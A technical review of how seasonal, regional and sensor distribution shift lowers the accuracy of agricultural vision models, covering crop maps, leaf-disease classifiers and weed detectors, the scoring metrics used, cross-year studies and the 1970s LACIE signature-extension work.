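# Seasonal Distribution Shift in Agricultural Vision Models and Its Lessons for Deployed AI

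## What changes in a field from one season to the next

Agricultural vision models are machine-learning systems that extract information from images of farmland, such as which crop is on a parcel, which disease is on a leaf, or where a weed is. Engineers train them on images labeled with the correct answers, and farmers and government agencies then use them on other fields and in later years. By then the images have changed. Spring may have come weeks early, soybean may have replaced maize, and the sprayer may have new cameras. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. On farms, much of this shift recurs every year with the seasons, but no season exactly repeats an earlier one.

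### Three kinds of system

A crop-type map assigns a crop to each pixel or parcel. Governments use these maps for statistics and to check subsidy claims. Mapping crops usually takes a whole season of satellite images, because many crops look alike on any single day. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) explains that crops differ in their phenology, the timing of growth stages such as emergence, flowering and ripening.

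*SwissCrop25* (Lauber, Turkoglu and colleagues, 2026) pairs seven years of satellite images of Switzerland (2019 to 2025) with the crop that farmers declared for each parcel. The images come from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which pass over the country every two or three days and record visible and infrared light. Green leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared, so the index NDVI, calculated as (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red), measures greenness. Each pixel's NDVI values trace a curve over the year. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and it greens up early in spring and has yellowed by about July. They sow maize in spring, so its curve stays low for weeks longer and peaks in late summer.

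A neural network then processes the series of images, using all the colour bands, not just the greenness index. *T3S*, by Turkoglu, Ledain and colleagues (2025), describes one such network, U-TAE. It compresses each image separately into a set of features. An attention stage then weights each date by how useful it proved in training and combines the dates into one summary. A last stage expands the summary into a map with one score per crop at every pixel. A softmax function usually then rescales the scores into estimated probabilities that sum to 1 (Mohammadi Foumani, Miller and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression*), and the map shows the crop with the highest probability at each pixel. Because images from neighbouring dates contain similar information, Turkoglu and colleagues use only 24 of the roughly 110 images in a season, which lowered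 accuracy by 0.2 points on a French benchmark. Other groups start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and then used or fine-tuned for many tasks.

A leaf-disease classifier has much less information because it works from a single photograph, often taken with a phone, and has no record of change over time. Software scales the photograph to a fixed size, and a network turns the pixels into features, such as the colour of a spot or the shape of its edge. A last layer then gives one score to each disease on its list and one to "healthy". The effects of the leaf's age, the stage of infection, the light and the background are all mixed together in the picture. Because the list is fixed, the classifier gives any disease missing from the training data one of the existing labels.

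Weed detectors return positions as well as names because a spraying or weeding machine needs the weeds' locations, according to *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026). In *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used photographs that a drone took about ten metres above a soybean field in North Dakota in the summer of 2022. Software stitched the overlapping photographs into one mosaic with map coordinates and cut it into tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. The detector draws boxes around the weeds in each tile and labels each box with a species and a confidence score. Plotting the centres of the boxes gives a map of weed patches, which a farmer can use to plan where to spray.

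A sprayer does the same work while moving. John Deere (2025) says the boom-mounted cameras on its See & Spray machines scan more than 2,500 square feet a second at up to 15 miles an hour and trigger individual nozzles. In *Sense and Act Technology Brings Sharper Precision to Spraying*, an article for the farm magazine *Progressive Farmer*, Miller (2025) reported that the computer has about 30 milliseconds per picture. That is too short for anyone to check a decision before the herbicide leaves the nozzle.

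### Distribution shift, defined

Write x for an input (a tile, a photograph, a year's series of images) and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of the two. Distribution shift between a time t and a later time t + w means that

P_t(x, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(x, y).

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use this definition under the name concept drift, the usual term in research on data streams. The joint distribution also factorises in two equivalent ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses to sort the kinds of shift:

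P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a weed detector trained on images from a run of dry, bright days may later have to process images with fog, hard shadows or wet black soil. The correct label for a pigweed is the same, but few training images looked like the new ones.

Label shift is a change in the class shares, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Crop rotation causes it. *A Leaf-Level Dataset for Soybean-Cotton Detection and Segmentation* (2025) describes farms that alternate soybean with cotton or maize, so each rotation replaces the entire crop in any one of their fields. Across a whole country, these changes should largely cancel, since some farmers switch to soybean as others switch away from it.

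Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), where the same input now has a different correct answer. University of Minnesota Extension's *When corn becomes a weed* gives a farm example. Kernels left over from one year's corn harvest germinate in the next year's soybean, where this "volunteer" corn is a weed that cuts soybean yields by 10 to 50%. The correct label for a close-up of a corn plant was "crop" last summer and is "weed" now. How far this counts as concept shift depends on what x contains. If the picture shows the soybean rows around the plant, or the model also receives the farmer's planting record, the input again determines the correct label.

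Weather tends to cause more than one kind of shift at once. In Switzerland, an unusually warm winter had raised accumulated warmth by 53% by 1 April 2024, as Lauber and colleagues report, and winter wheat greened up early. This changed the inputs and probably also what they meant, because a curve that would point to an earlier cereal such as winter barley in a normal year could now belong to wheat.

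The definition also leaves out causes. If fewer pixels than usual are green in late March, farmers may have sown less winter wheat, or a cold spring may have delayed it, and the images could look much the same either way. If farmers sowed less, the model needs at most an adjustment to the crop shares it expects. If the wheat is late, the model will misread the curves themselves. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that changes with different causes can have similar effects on P(x, y) and still need quite different remedies. It proposes classifying shifts by which part of the data-generating process has changed, which suits farming well because agronomists understand many of the causes.

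### Days, years and decades

The fastest changes happen within a season. The soybeans in the North Dakota photographs were at an early stage, when weeds do the most damage to yield. A few weeks later the same field has taller weeds, a closing canopy and little bare soil, and the detector was not trained on any of these conditions. Weed datasets are often this narrow, covering a single place, growth stage or species, according to *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues, 2026). The start and end of a season can also be hard to define. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a set of guidelines for map-makers, notes that the satellite products that date the growing period assume at most two crop cycles a year, which is wrong where farmers grow more.

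Then there are differences between years. Turkoglu and colleagues trained and tested on the Swiss seasons of 2021, which was cool and wet, and of 2022 and 2023, the two warmest years on record at the time, at 1.6 and 1.4 °C above the 1991–2020 norm. They plotted greenness for individual parcels in 2021 and 2022, and the curves have much the same shape in both years but sit at different dates. For a network that indexes its images by calendar date, each growth stage has moved to another place in the series. (Some researchers therefore count time in accumulated warmth, or thermal time.)

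Fields also change more slowly, as the climate warms and breeders replace varieties with others that ripen earlier or have different leaves. Manufacturers change the sensors too. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Introduces See & Spray Gen 2* (2026) reports upgraded cameras on the sprayers for model year 2027. With only a few seasons of records, it is hard to tell a warm year from a warming climate. If a detector misses weeds one June, the cause may be a late growth stage, an unusual year or a new soybean variety, and the number of misses doesn't show which.

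Researchers also classify shifts by how they unfold over time. A sudden shift replaces the old conditions at once, as when a sensor fails or a farm buys a sprayer with different cameras. In a gradual shift, old and new conditions mix while the new ones become more common, as when a new crop variety spreads from farm to farm. In a recurring shift, earlier conditions return after an interval. *Handling Concept Drifts in Regression Problems* (Baier, Hofmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ice cream sales in summer.

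When a shift recurs, old data and old models become useful again. Majidi, Khomh and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps*, stored earlier models and reused them whenever similar data returned. On five time-series datasets, this performed about as well as retraining on a schedule, at one eighth of the cost. How much a farm could gain this way depends on how closely a new season resembles an old one. In the Swiss curves, seasons resemble each other in the order of events but not in their dates.

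### Why labels come late

Label delay is the time between a model's prediction and the arrival of the label needed to check it. It can be short. Baier and colleagues predicted taxi demand in New York and received the true figure an hour later, so they could switch between two models as soon as one's error fell below the other's.

Food-security agencies and commodity traders want crop-type maps well before harvest, so for much of its useful life a map has no labels from its own season to check it against. Swiss farmers, for example, declare the main crop of each parcel, which the rules fix by 1 June, but the federal agriculture office publishes the declarations only once a year. The declarations also record what the farmer intended, and whether a field of maize ends up as grain or silage is decided at harvest. Lauber and colleagues could not measure how often the declarations are wrong, because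 no harvest observations or inspections exist at national scale.

Weeds and diseases have no administrative record, so someone with the right knowledge has to make each label. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that drawing boxes around weeds takes expert knowledge of both the crop and the weed species. A disease label may need a plant pathologist or a laboratory culture.

Kody Came, a Kansas farmer, told Miller that in his first year with See & Spray, the system could not tell velvetleaf, a weed, from soybean, so it left the weed unsprayed. An update had fixed this by the second year. The head of the Deere subsidiary that builds the system told Miller that retraining the model takes about 36 hours, plus a day or two for testing. If so, computing time accounts for very little of the wait, and most of it must have been spent finding the right images, labelling them and getting the new model to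 the farm.

### Three ways to hold data back

Developers estimate a model's accuracy on labelled data held out of training, and their choice of data determines which shifts the test can detect.

Wang and colleagues split their images at random, with 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 10% for testing. All the images came from one farm in one summer, and neighbouring tiles overlapped by 10%, so a test tile may share a strip of ground with a training tile. Their best score, 86.9% on a measure defined in the next part, describes how well the detector works on unseen tiles from a field it was trained on.

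In a leave-one-site-out test, researchers train a model on all but one field, farm or region, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each site. Prabhakar and colleagues ran a harder test, training on one dataset and testing on a different one.

The leave-one-year-out test holds back a whole year of data, and it comes closest to measuring how well a system will work next season. Lauber and colleagues held back each year from 2021 to 2025 in turn, used the year before it for validation and trained on all the rest. This is somewhat easier than real use for two reasons. The model tested on 2021 trains on data from 2022 to 2025, which nobody would have had in 2021, and only the 2025 test follows the true order of events. The same fields also appear in every year, by design, because a national agency maps the same land each time. Turkoglu and colleagues also call their design leave-one-year-out,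 but they train on a single season and test on the other two, which is a harder task.

### Scores, and what an average can hide

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly. It is the most natural score, but it is misleading for crops because a few crops cover most of the land. In the Swiss data, the most common class outnumbers the rarest by more than 180,000 to 1.

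An invented example shows the trouble. A model classifies 1,000 parcels, of which 20 grow tobacco, a genuine minority crop in Switzerland.

| True crop | Predicted wheat | Predicted maize | Predicted tobacco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 570 | 30 | 0 | 600 |
| Maize | 20 | 360 | 0 | 380 |
| Tobacco | 2 | 17 | 1 | 20 |

The 931 correct answers on the diagonal give an overall accuracy of 93.1%. The model missed 19 of the 20 tobacco parcels, but finding them all would have raised accuracy only to 95.0%.

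Other scores are calculated separately for each crop. Precision is the share of parcels predicted as tobacco that are tobacco (here 1 of 1), and recall is the share of tobacco parcels that the model found (1 of 20). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is about 10% for tobacco, 96% for wheat and 91% for maize. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over crops, so tobacco counts as much as wheat. Here it is 65.5%. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of parcels correctly predicted as a crop divided by the number that either are that crop or were predicted to be. It is 1 in 20 for tobacco, and the average over crops, called mean IoU, is 60.3%.

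Real models differ in this way. In the Swiss leave-one-year-out tests, the U-TAE and TSViT networks had similar overall accuracy, at 77.7% and 77.1%, but their mean IoU was 35.8% and 48.1%. Overall accuracy alone does not show that TSViT was much better at the rare crops.

The usual score for detectors is mAP50. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the hand-drawn box, now measured in area, is at least 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold yields more boxes, usually with higher recall and lower precision, and the area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for one species. The mean over species is mAP50, which can also obscure large differences between them. One small detector that Wang and colleagues tested scored 75% overall, but 95% for ragweed and 37% for morningglory, whose plants often fill only a few tens of pixels. The ragweed figure is unreliable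 because the whole dataset held only 46 examples, and a tenth of that is four or five plants. Small samples of rare classes add noise to any score that weights all classes equally.

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence are correct. To compute the error, Lauber and colleagues sort the predictions into 15 bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. U-TAE had an error of 0.77%, against 1.86% for TSViT, so it was better calibrated overall even though it was worse at rare crops. However, the average is taken over pixels and includes forest and water, so good calibration on common types of land cover can hide poor calibration on tobacco.

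## How far accuracy falls in a new field, region or year

Almost all researchers agree that distribution shift lowers accuracy, though they disagree about how to deal with it. The size of the drop depends on what has changed between training and use. Many tests change the camera, the place and the season at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the drop.

### Leaf photographs from the laboratory and the farm

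Much of the early work on leaf disease used PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 photographs of leaves from 14 crops, nearly all taken in a laboratory against a plain background. In 2016 Mohanty and colleagues trained networks on it and tested them on photographs from the field. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) reports that accuracy fell to just above 31%. Guessing at random among the 38 labels would have scored below 3%, so the networks had learned something about disease, but too little for a farmer to rely on.

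In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2,152 potato leaves from PlantVillage, still a common training set, and tested them on 945 photographs from a phone app, published collections in Africa and Peru, and the internet. Older networks, which build features from small patches of the image, were less robust to the change than newer ones that compare distant parts of the image directly. Label shift probably explains some of the difficulty, since 7% of the training leaves were healthy, against 28% of the test leaves. Hilal, Sofi and Goel (2026), in *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets*, still name heavy reliance on laboratory images as a key reason so few of these systems reach farms.

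AgriPath measures the gap most directly. Mooraj and colleagues merged public datasets into 111,307 photographs covering 65 combinations of crop and disease, and labelled each photograph as laboratory or field according to its source dataset. Using a more balanced subset of about 28,000, they trained each of seven models three times: on laboratory photographs only, on field photographs only, and on both. The table gives macro-F1 percentages for three of the models.

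| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Laboratory | 96.7 | 97.5 | 94.1 |
| Laboratory | Field | 4.3 | 6.3 | 24.6 |
| Field | Field | 73.2 | 78.8 | 73.8 |
| Field | Laboratory | 13.4 | 12.8 | 20.7 |
| Both | Laboratory | 97.2 | 97.1 | 92.8 |
| Both | Field | 69.9 | 74.6 | 78.4 |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are patch-based networks, an older type of model. Mooraj and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that had already learned from images paired with text. It outputs the name of the disease in words.

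ConvNeXt-Tiny's score fell from 97.5 on laboratory photographs to 6.3 on field photographs, but this drop overstates the effect of the shift itself. Field photographs are harder to classify even for a network trained on them. That network scored 78.8, so about 19 of the 91 points lost come from the difficulty of the pictures and the other 72 from training on the wrong kind. Networks trained only on field photographs also did badly on clean laboratory ones, scoring about 13, although these should have been easier to classify.

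Two features of the design make the gap look larger than a change of background alone would make it. Mooraj and colleagues could balance the two settings only where enough photographs existed, and some diseases have few field pictures. A network cannot learn to identify a disease from so few examples, whatever the background, and macro-F1 weights every disease equally. The laboratory and field pictures also come from different datasets, so the cameras, the countries and the people who labelled the leaves probably differed too.

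### Leaves from a different field

AgriPath's field score of 78.8 may be higher than the network would get on a farm it has never seen, because Mooraj and colleagues split the photographs at random within each class. A test leaf can therefore come from the same field as the training leaves, perhaps from a neighbouring plant.

Shibuya and colleagues measured how far performance falls in a new field, using more than 220,000 photographs of several crops, all taken in real fields rather than laboratories. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2025) reports the result. Macro-F1 was between 98.2 and 99.5% when the training and test photographs came from the same field, and between 49.6 and 87.6% when the test photographs came from other fields. The loss is at least 10 points and possibly as much as 50.

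Nogami and colleagues attribute the gap to similarities among photographs from the same field, which share a crop variety, background, camera, framing and even a typical look of the disease. The symptoms often cover only a tiny part of the picture, so a network can reach a near-perfect score by learning the surroundings that happen to go with each disease in that field. This works under a random split because the same surroundings appear in the test set. Shibuya and colleagues found that cutting out the background helped only a little, which suggests that the leaves themselves also have features specific to their field.

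Nogami and colleagues then ran a stricter test on 223,073 photographs of cucumber, tomato and aubergine leaves from 23 fields, keeping training and test fields apart. A standard network averaged an F1 of 47.7% over the cucumber classes, but its scores ranged from 69.1% on powdery mildew to 3.8% on grey mould and 1.7% on bacterial spot. Grey mould had only 643 training photographs, but bacterial spot had 4,362, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the low scores. On tomato, the same kind of network scored 95.4% for powdery mildew, which leaves a white coating that looks much the same anywhere. A single figure for the loss in a new field is therefore not much use to a grower worried about one disease.

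In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) used three collections totalling 5,419 photographs, one taken in a studio against a white background and two in fields. Paul trained three kinds of network on each collection, using three random starting points, and tested them on the other two collections. Macro-F1 averaged 0.719 within a collection and 0.436 across collections, a relative fall of 39%.

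The networks averaged 0.719, but they did well only on the studio collection, where they scored 0.90. On the two field collections they scored 0.62 and 0.64 before any transfer. Paul points out that weak starting models may account for part of the gap.

The 39% result is worse than it sounds, because the transfer tests should have been easier. Paul's tests within a collection covered all of its diseases, while each transfer test covered only the two or three classes that both collections shared. If classes are equally common, random guessing scores 0.5 on two classes and 0.33 on three, an average of 0.44 across his six pairs. The transferred networks scored about the same. Results varied a good deal between pairs. Training on one of the field collections and testing on the studio pictures gave 0.60, and the reverse gave 0.37.

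Paul ran two tests to find the cause. He replaced the networks with DINOv2, a foundation model pretrained on unlabelled images, and trained only a final layer on the rice leaves. It scored 0.721 within collections and 0.451 across them, almost the same as the other networks, so the drop is not specific to one type of network. He also blacked out everything except the leaf, which raised the transfer score by 0.066 on average but left most of the gap. That increase is suggestive (p = 0.062) and fits what Shibuya and colleagues found about backgrounds.

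### Weed detectors on unfamiliar datasets

The broadest comparison for weeds is *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, which covers seven public datasets. The researchers trained one detector on each dataset and tested it on all seven. The labeled species differ between datasets, so the researchers merged all weeds into a single class for this experiment. Crop plants remained in the images, and detecting one as a weed counted as a false positive.

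The score was mAP50:95, a stricter measure than mAP50. It averages the result over ten thresholds for the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, from 0.50 to 0.95. The detectors averaged 0.603 on their own datasets and 0.148 on the other six, a relative fall of about 75%.

Switching datasets changes nearly everything at once. One collection comes from a camera on a farm vehicle in young maize, another from smartphones in cotton, a third from a downward-facing camera on a robot among maize and beans, and a fourth partly from greenhouses. The weeds also differ, and a detector trained only on Palmer amaranth, a tall broad-leaved plant, cannot be expected to recognise ryegrass as a weed. It is also likely to mark unfamiliar crop seedlings as weeds, and each false detection lowers its score. Both errors come from unfamiliar plants and would occur even if the light, soil and camera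 had stayed the same.

The loss was much smaller when the species matched. The two best transfers, which scored 0.562 and 0.551, were both to the dataset devoted to Palmer amaranth from datasets that include that weed. A detector trained on the Palmer amaranth dataset itself scored about 0.72. The better of the two source datasets was also photographed on fallow ground, like some of the target photographs, so the similar background may have helped.

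The strict score also adds to the apparent loss by penalizing small differences in how boxes are drawn. Suppose a detector finds a weed and draws a box of the right size, but places it a tenth of its width too far right and a tenth of its height too low. The overlap is 0.68, and the box counts as correct at only four of the ten thresholds. Datasets differ in how tightly people drew the boxes, and for the robot's pictures the researchers computed boxes from plant outlines. A detector that has learned one convention loses points under another, even when it has found the plant and a sprayer would have hit it.

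The figure of 0.603 is also inflated. Five of the seven datasets had no official split into training and test images, so the researchers split them at random, and images from the same field and day probably ended up in both sets.

### Crop maps in another year

With satellite images, researchers can test a model on a different year while keeping the sensor and the land the same. In some countries, the government also publishes crop labels each year. In *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied three sites in the northern part of the American corn and soybean belt, each about 185 by 170 kilometres. They trained models on Landsat 8 images from 2023 to separate corn, soybean and everything else, then applied them to 2022 images of the same land. Landsat 8 is an American satellite that returns every 16 days and records pixels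 30 metres wide.

For comparison, a second set of models was trained on 9,000 labelled pixels from 2022 itself. The difference between the two sets is a fair estimate of how much the change of year lowers accuracy, because the place, the sensor and the list of crops stayed the same.

Accuracy fell only slightly at two of the three sites, where the greenness curves and a measure of water stress followed much the same course in both years. The best transferred models there came close to those trained on 2022. The third site had a cool, wet spring in 2022 and a severe drought late in the season, and greenness lagged behind 2023 all summer. Every transferred model did worse there. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, generally lost more accuracy than neural networks. A decision tree relies on values tied to the calendar, such as a pixel's greenness in the tenth week,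 and late growth changes those values. Random forests lost less accuracy when Long and colleagues centred each pixel's series on its own date of peak greenness.

The models trained on 2022 data were more accurate than the transferred models at all three sites, even the two easy ones, although they used 9,000 labelled pixels and the transferred models used 400,000. At the difficult site, Long and colleagues also trained on a mixture of 2021 and 2023 data, keeping the total amount of training data constant. The mixture improved accuracy on all three classes compared with 2023 data alone.

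Long and colleagues ran the same comparison for a change of sensor and a change of place. With the best method of preparing the images, models trained on Landsat 8 and tested on the older Landsat 7, using the same year and pixels, averaged 89.6, 87.9 and 92.9% accuracy at the three sites. Models tested on the sensor they were trained on scored roughly 94 to 95%. A broken part on Landsat 7 left gaps in its images, so accuracy might be higher with another pair of satellites.

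Models trained at the first site were tested at three others, all within 2023. At a neighbouring site in the same farming belt, the best transferred model reached 92.1%, against 95.2% for one trained locally. Further south, in a different climate, many of the transferred models found less than half of the corn. In Vojvodina, Serbia, the best transferred model reached 74.8%, against 85.5% for local training. Farms there average 3.6 hectares, and a 30-metre pixel often covers parts of two crops, which is probably one reason even the local model did poorly.

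A weakness of the American tests is that their labels come from the Cropland Data Layer, a yearly US Department of Agriculture map that is itself the output of a classifier and is 85 to 95% accurate for the main crops. To avoid its errors, Long and colleagues kept corn and soybean pixels only where the map showed a regular pattern over eight years, such as corn every other year. This kept 45 to 59% of those pixels at the three sites and excluded land with a less regular history. If the excluded fields are also harder to classify in an unusual year, accuracy falls more with a change of year than the study measured.

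Three sites and one pair of years are too few to show how often a season like the one at the third site occurs. The seven-year Swiss benchmark is better suited to that question because Lauber and colleagues held out five different years.

Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, cover a longer gap. They trained on about 133,000 American pixels from 2023 and tested on about 31,000 from each of 2020 and 2017, with seven classes that include rice, wheat, cotton and sugarcane. They compared three approaches. CropNet, a small network, reads a series of Sentinel-2 images at five-day steps. Presto and AlphaEarth are foundation models that summarize a pixel's satellite record as a short list of numbers, which a simple classifier then uses to assign the crop. The table shows overall accuracy, in percent, for models trained only on American data from 2023,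 including two tests in other countries.

| Model | US 2020 | US 2017 | France 2023 | Argentina 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 96.3 | 95.1 | 61.7 | 29.3 |
| CropNet | 92.7 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
| Presto | 87.7 | 85.4 | 62.2 | 33.4 |

Tong and Wang give no comparable score for unseen American pixels from 2023, so the exact loss from a change of year is unknown. Because no model can score above 100%, AlphaEarth lost at most about 4 points in 2020 and 5 in 2017, and CropNet lost at most about 7 in 2020 and 9 in 2017. So for the main crops of one large country, a model can remain useful six years away from its training data.

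All three models did worse on 2017 than on 2020. Tong and Wang take this as a sign that a longer gap brings a larger shift. That may be right, but two test years are too few to separate the effect of a long gap from that of an unusual season, and the years also differed in other ways. The second Sentinel-2 satellite went into orbit only in March 2017, so there are fewer images of each pixel from that year. The mixed "other" class also made up 29% of the 2017 sample, against 21% of the training data.

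AlphaEarth is the most accurate of the three across years and the least accurate in Argentina, where it was right less than a third of the time. Tong and Wang suspect that its numbers contain information about the region as well as the crop. That information would help the classifier within the United States, where it stays valid from year to year, but mislead it abroad. A calendar mismatch may also explain part of the Argentine result. AlphaEarth summarises a calendar year, but the southern growing season runs across New Year, and Tong and Wang shifted CropNet's images by six months to match. The mismatch cannot explain AlphaEarth's drop to 61.7% in France. High accuracy in a new year is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy in a new country, and the reverse is probably true too.

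### Why the year is hard to isolate on the ground

In their satellite study, Long and colleagues kept the place and the camera fixed and let only the year change. Few studies of leaf disease or weeds do this. AgriPath, the rice study and the weed benchmark all switch whole datasets. Shibuya and colleagues switched fields, but photographs from different fields often come from different dates or years, so the season may account for some of the 10 to 50 point drop they found.

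Nogami and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of a new season, though not by design. For a few diseases they had no second field to test on, so they used photographs from a completely different season. Their results list these diseases with the rest, so a reader cannot tell which scores reflect a new season and which a new field.

Crop rotation makes it harder to measure the effect of a new year alone, because a detector that returns to last summer's field may also face a new crop. The cleanest test would use a research station that plants the same crop on neighbouring plots each year, photographs them with one camera at the same growth stages, and has the same people label the pictures. Researchers could then compare a detector trained on the first year's pictures with one trained on the second year's, testing both on the second year. A further test using pictures taken on the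 same calendar date each year would show how much of the loss comes from the crop being earlier or later.

Without such a test, it is very uncertain how much accuracy a weed detector will lose in a second summer on the same farm. The cross-dataset figure of 75% is almost certainly too pessimistic, because the farm keeps its camera and most of its weed species. The few points that crop maps lose between similar years are probably too optimistic, because satellites look almost straight down at about the same hour on every pass, and a season of images can make up for a few bad days. A camera on a sprayer passes each plant once, in that day's light and soil conditions.

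## The view that a model can be corrected without new labels

Some of the difference between two fields, or two seasons, is unrelated to what is growing there. Haze brightens a satellite image, a low sun darkens it, and a warm spring moves greenness curves forward by weeks. If changes like these are the main ones, engineers can estimate them from the new images alone, undo them, and keep using the labels they already have. Adjusting a model or its inputs with only unlabelled data is called unsupervised adaptation. It is the oldest view on how to deal with distribution shift in farming, and it is attractive because labels arrive so late.

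### Signature extension in the 1970s

NASA began the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE) in late 1974. According to Erb (1979), in *An Overview of LACIE and the Outlook for Satellite Crop Inventory*, its purpose was to build a "proof of concept" system for estimating wheat production from satellite images. Over 40 months, the experiment grew from local tests of acreage to monitoring both acreage and yield globally.

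LACIE classified farmland in segments measuring 9 by 11 kilometres. A computer compared each pixel in a segment with the signatures of wheat and of everything else. The signature of wheat was the average brightness of wheat pixels in each of the satellite's four bands, together with how the pixels varied around that average. To get these signatures, someone had to identify example fields, which was slow work across many segments. LACIE's planners therefore intended to learn signatures in one "training" segment and use them to classify "recognition" segments in the same general growing region, a method they called signature extension.

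Thadani (1977), who worked on the problem for a NASA contractor, described the effort as "generally unsuccessful". The signatures differed too much between segments. Some of the differences came from the air and the light, chiefly haze and the height of the sun, and the rest came from the ground, chiefly the colour and moisture of the soil. Engineers had a good model of the atmospheric differences but none of the ground differences.

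### Correcting for haze and sun angle

Haze and sun angle change the brightness x in each band approximately by a straight-line rule,

x′ = Ax + B,

where A stretches or compresses the differences between pixels and B adds the same amount to all of them. Mathematicians call this an affine transformation. With four bands there are only eight numbers to find.

Suppose that in the near-infrared band bare soil reads 30 and wheat reads 50 on a clear day, and that a simple classifier puts the boundary halfway between them, at 40. Haze scatters extra light into the camera and blocks some of the light from the ground, changing the readings to 0.9 × 30 + 10 = 37 and 0.9 × 50 + 10 = 55. A paler soil that read 35 on the clear day now reads 41.5, so the classifier mistakes it for wheat. Applying the same formula to the classifier's soil and wheat signatures moves the boundary to 46, which corrects the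 error.

The hard part is finding A and B without knowing which pixels are wheat. One physics-based approach is ATCOR, a program described in *Performance Tests of Signature Extension Algorithms* by Abotteen, Levy and colleagues. It estimates the haze from the brightness of dark targets in the image, then calculates A and B from the sun's position and a model of the atmosphere.

Another approach is cluster matching, in which a program groups pixels of similar brightness in each segment separately, without using labels. If the darkest group in one segment corresponds to the darkest in the other, and the brightest to the brightest, each match gives a pair of readings, and two pairs are enough to fix a straight line. The MASC (Multiplicative and Additive Signature Correction) algorithm of Henderson (1975) uses clusters this way to estimate the multiplier A and the offset B. It could run without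 human help, and Henderson reported very good results on all three pairs of datasets he tried. However, he scored it on pixels from the centres of fields, which are the easiest because none straddles two crops.

Later programs differed mainly in how they matched the clusters. One that Abotteen and colleagues tested ranks the clusters by brightness in each band and pairs those of equal rank. Any such method can go wrong if the two segments do not contain the same things. If the other segment has no barley, for example, the program may pair the training segment's barley cluster with the cluster of something else.

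Maximum-likelihood estimation avoids explicit matching. Thadani's version, MLEST, describes the training segment as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, one for each subclass k of wheat or non-wheat, with mean μ_k, covariance Σ_k and share π_k. After the affine change, the probability of seeing a pixel x in the new segment is

p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; Aμ_k + B, AΣ_kAᵀ),

where N is the normal distribution and A is now a matrix with the four stretching factors on its diagonal. The program starts from a guess and adjusts A and B step by step until the pixels in the new segment are as probable as possible. It can estimate the shares of wheat and non-wheat too, which deals with label shift. This is useful because the share of wheat varies a lot from place to place. In the three Kansas counties where Abotteen and colleagues tested the algorithms, wheat covered between 25 and 58% of the test ground.

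### How well the corrections worked, and where they stopped

Abotteen and colleagues compared seven of these algorithms with local training. Their first test used simulated segments of wheat, barley, stubble and grass, with the second segment differing from the first by a known affine change. Uncorrected signatures were 44% less accurate than local ones on average, and using them detected no wheat in one of four simulated satellite passes. MLEST cut the loss to 1.7% and a cluster-matching method cut it to 9.4%.

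The second test used real Landsat images of the same Kansas fields on consecutive days, so the crops and soil were practically identical and only the air and viewing conditions changed. Uncorrected signatures lost 6.6%, MLEST lost 1.8%, and the fully automatic cluster-matching methods lost between 2.4 and 3.8%. The differences among the algorithms were not statistically significant. One version of a program that could re-estimate the whole signature of each class, not just A and B, lost 10.6%, more than with no correction, so a more flexible correction can do more harm when there are no labels to constrain it.

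Those results were about as good as the method could achieve, because the test had removed the differences on the ground. Other tests on real segments had mixed results. *An evaluation of the signature extension approach to large area crop inventories* covers two haze corrections, CROP-A and XSTAR. CROP-A made serious errors on some Kansas segments that had little haze, and classification got worse. XSTAR substantially improved accuracy over 23 sites in Kansas and 18 segments in North Dakota with a wide range of haze, when the classifier also rejected pixels that fitted no known class.

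The correction could work for haze but not for wet soil. Rain darkens bare ground a great deal but a closed wheat canopy hardly at all. Young wheat falls in between, because the satellite records leaves and soil together. No single A and B can describe this change, because its size depends on what is growing, which is what the classifier is meant to determine.

Thadani described the fallback of sorting the segments into groups with similar ground conditions and correcting for the atmosphere only within each group. This is sensible, but each group then needs its own training segment, so the method saves fewer labels. He also hoped that a version of MLEST that let the bands mix might model soil and atmosphere together, though he said only that this was possible.

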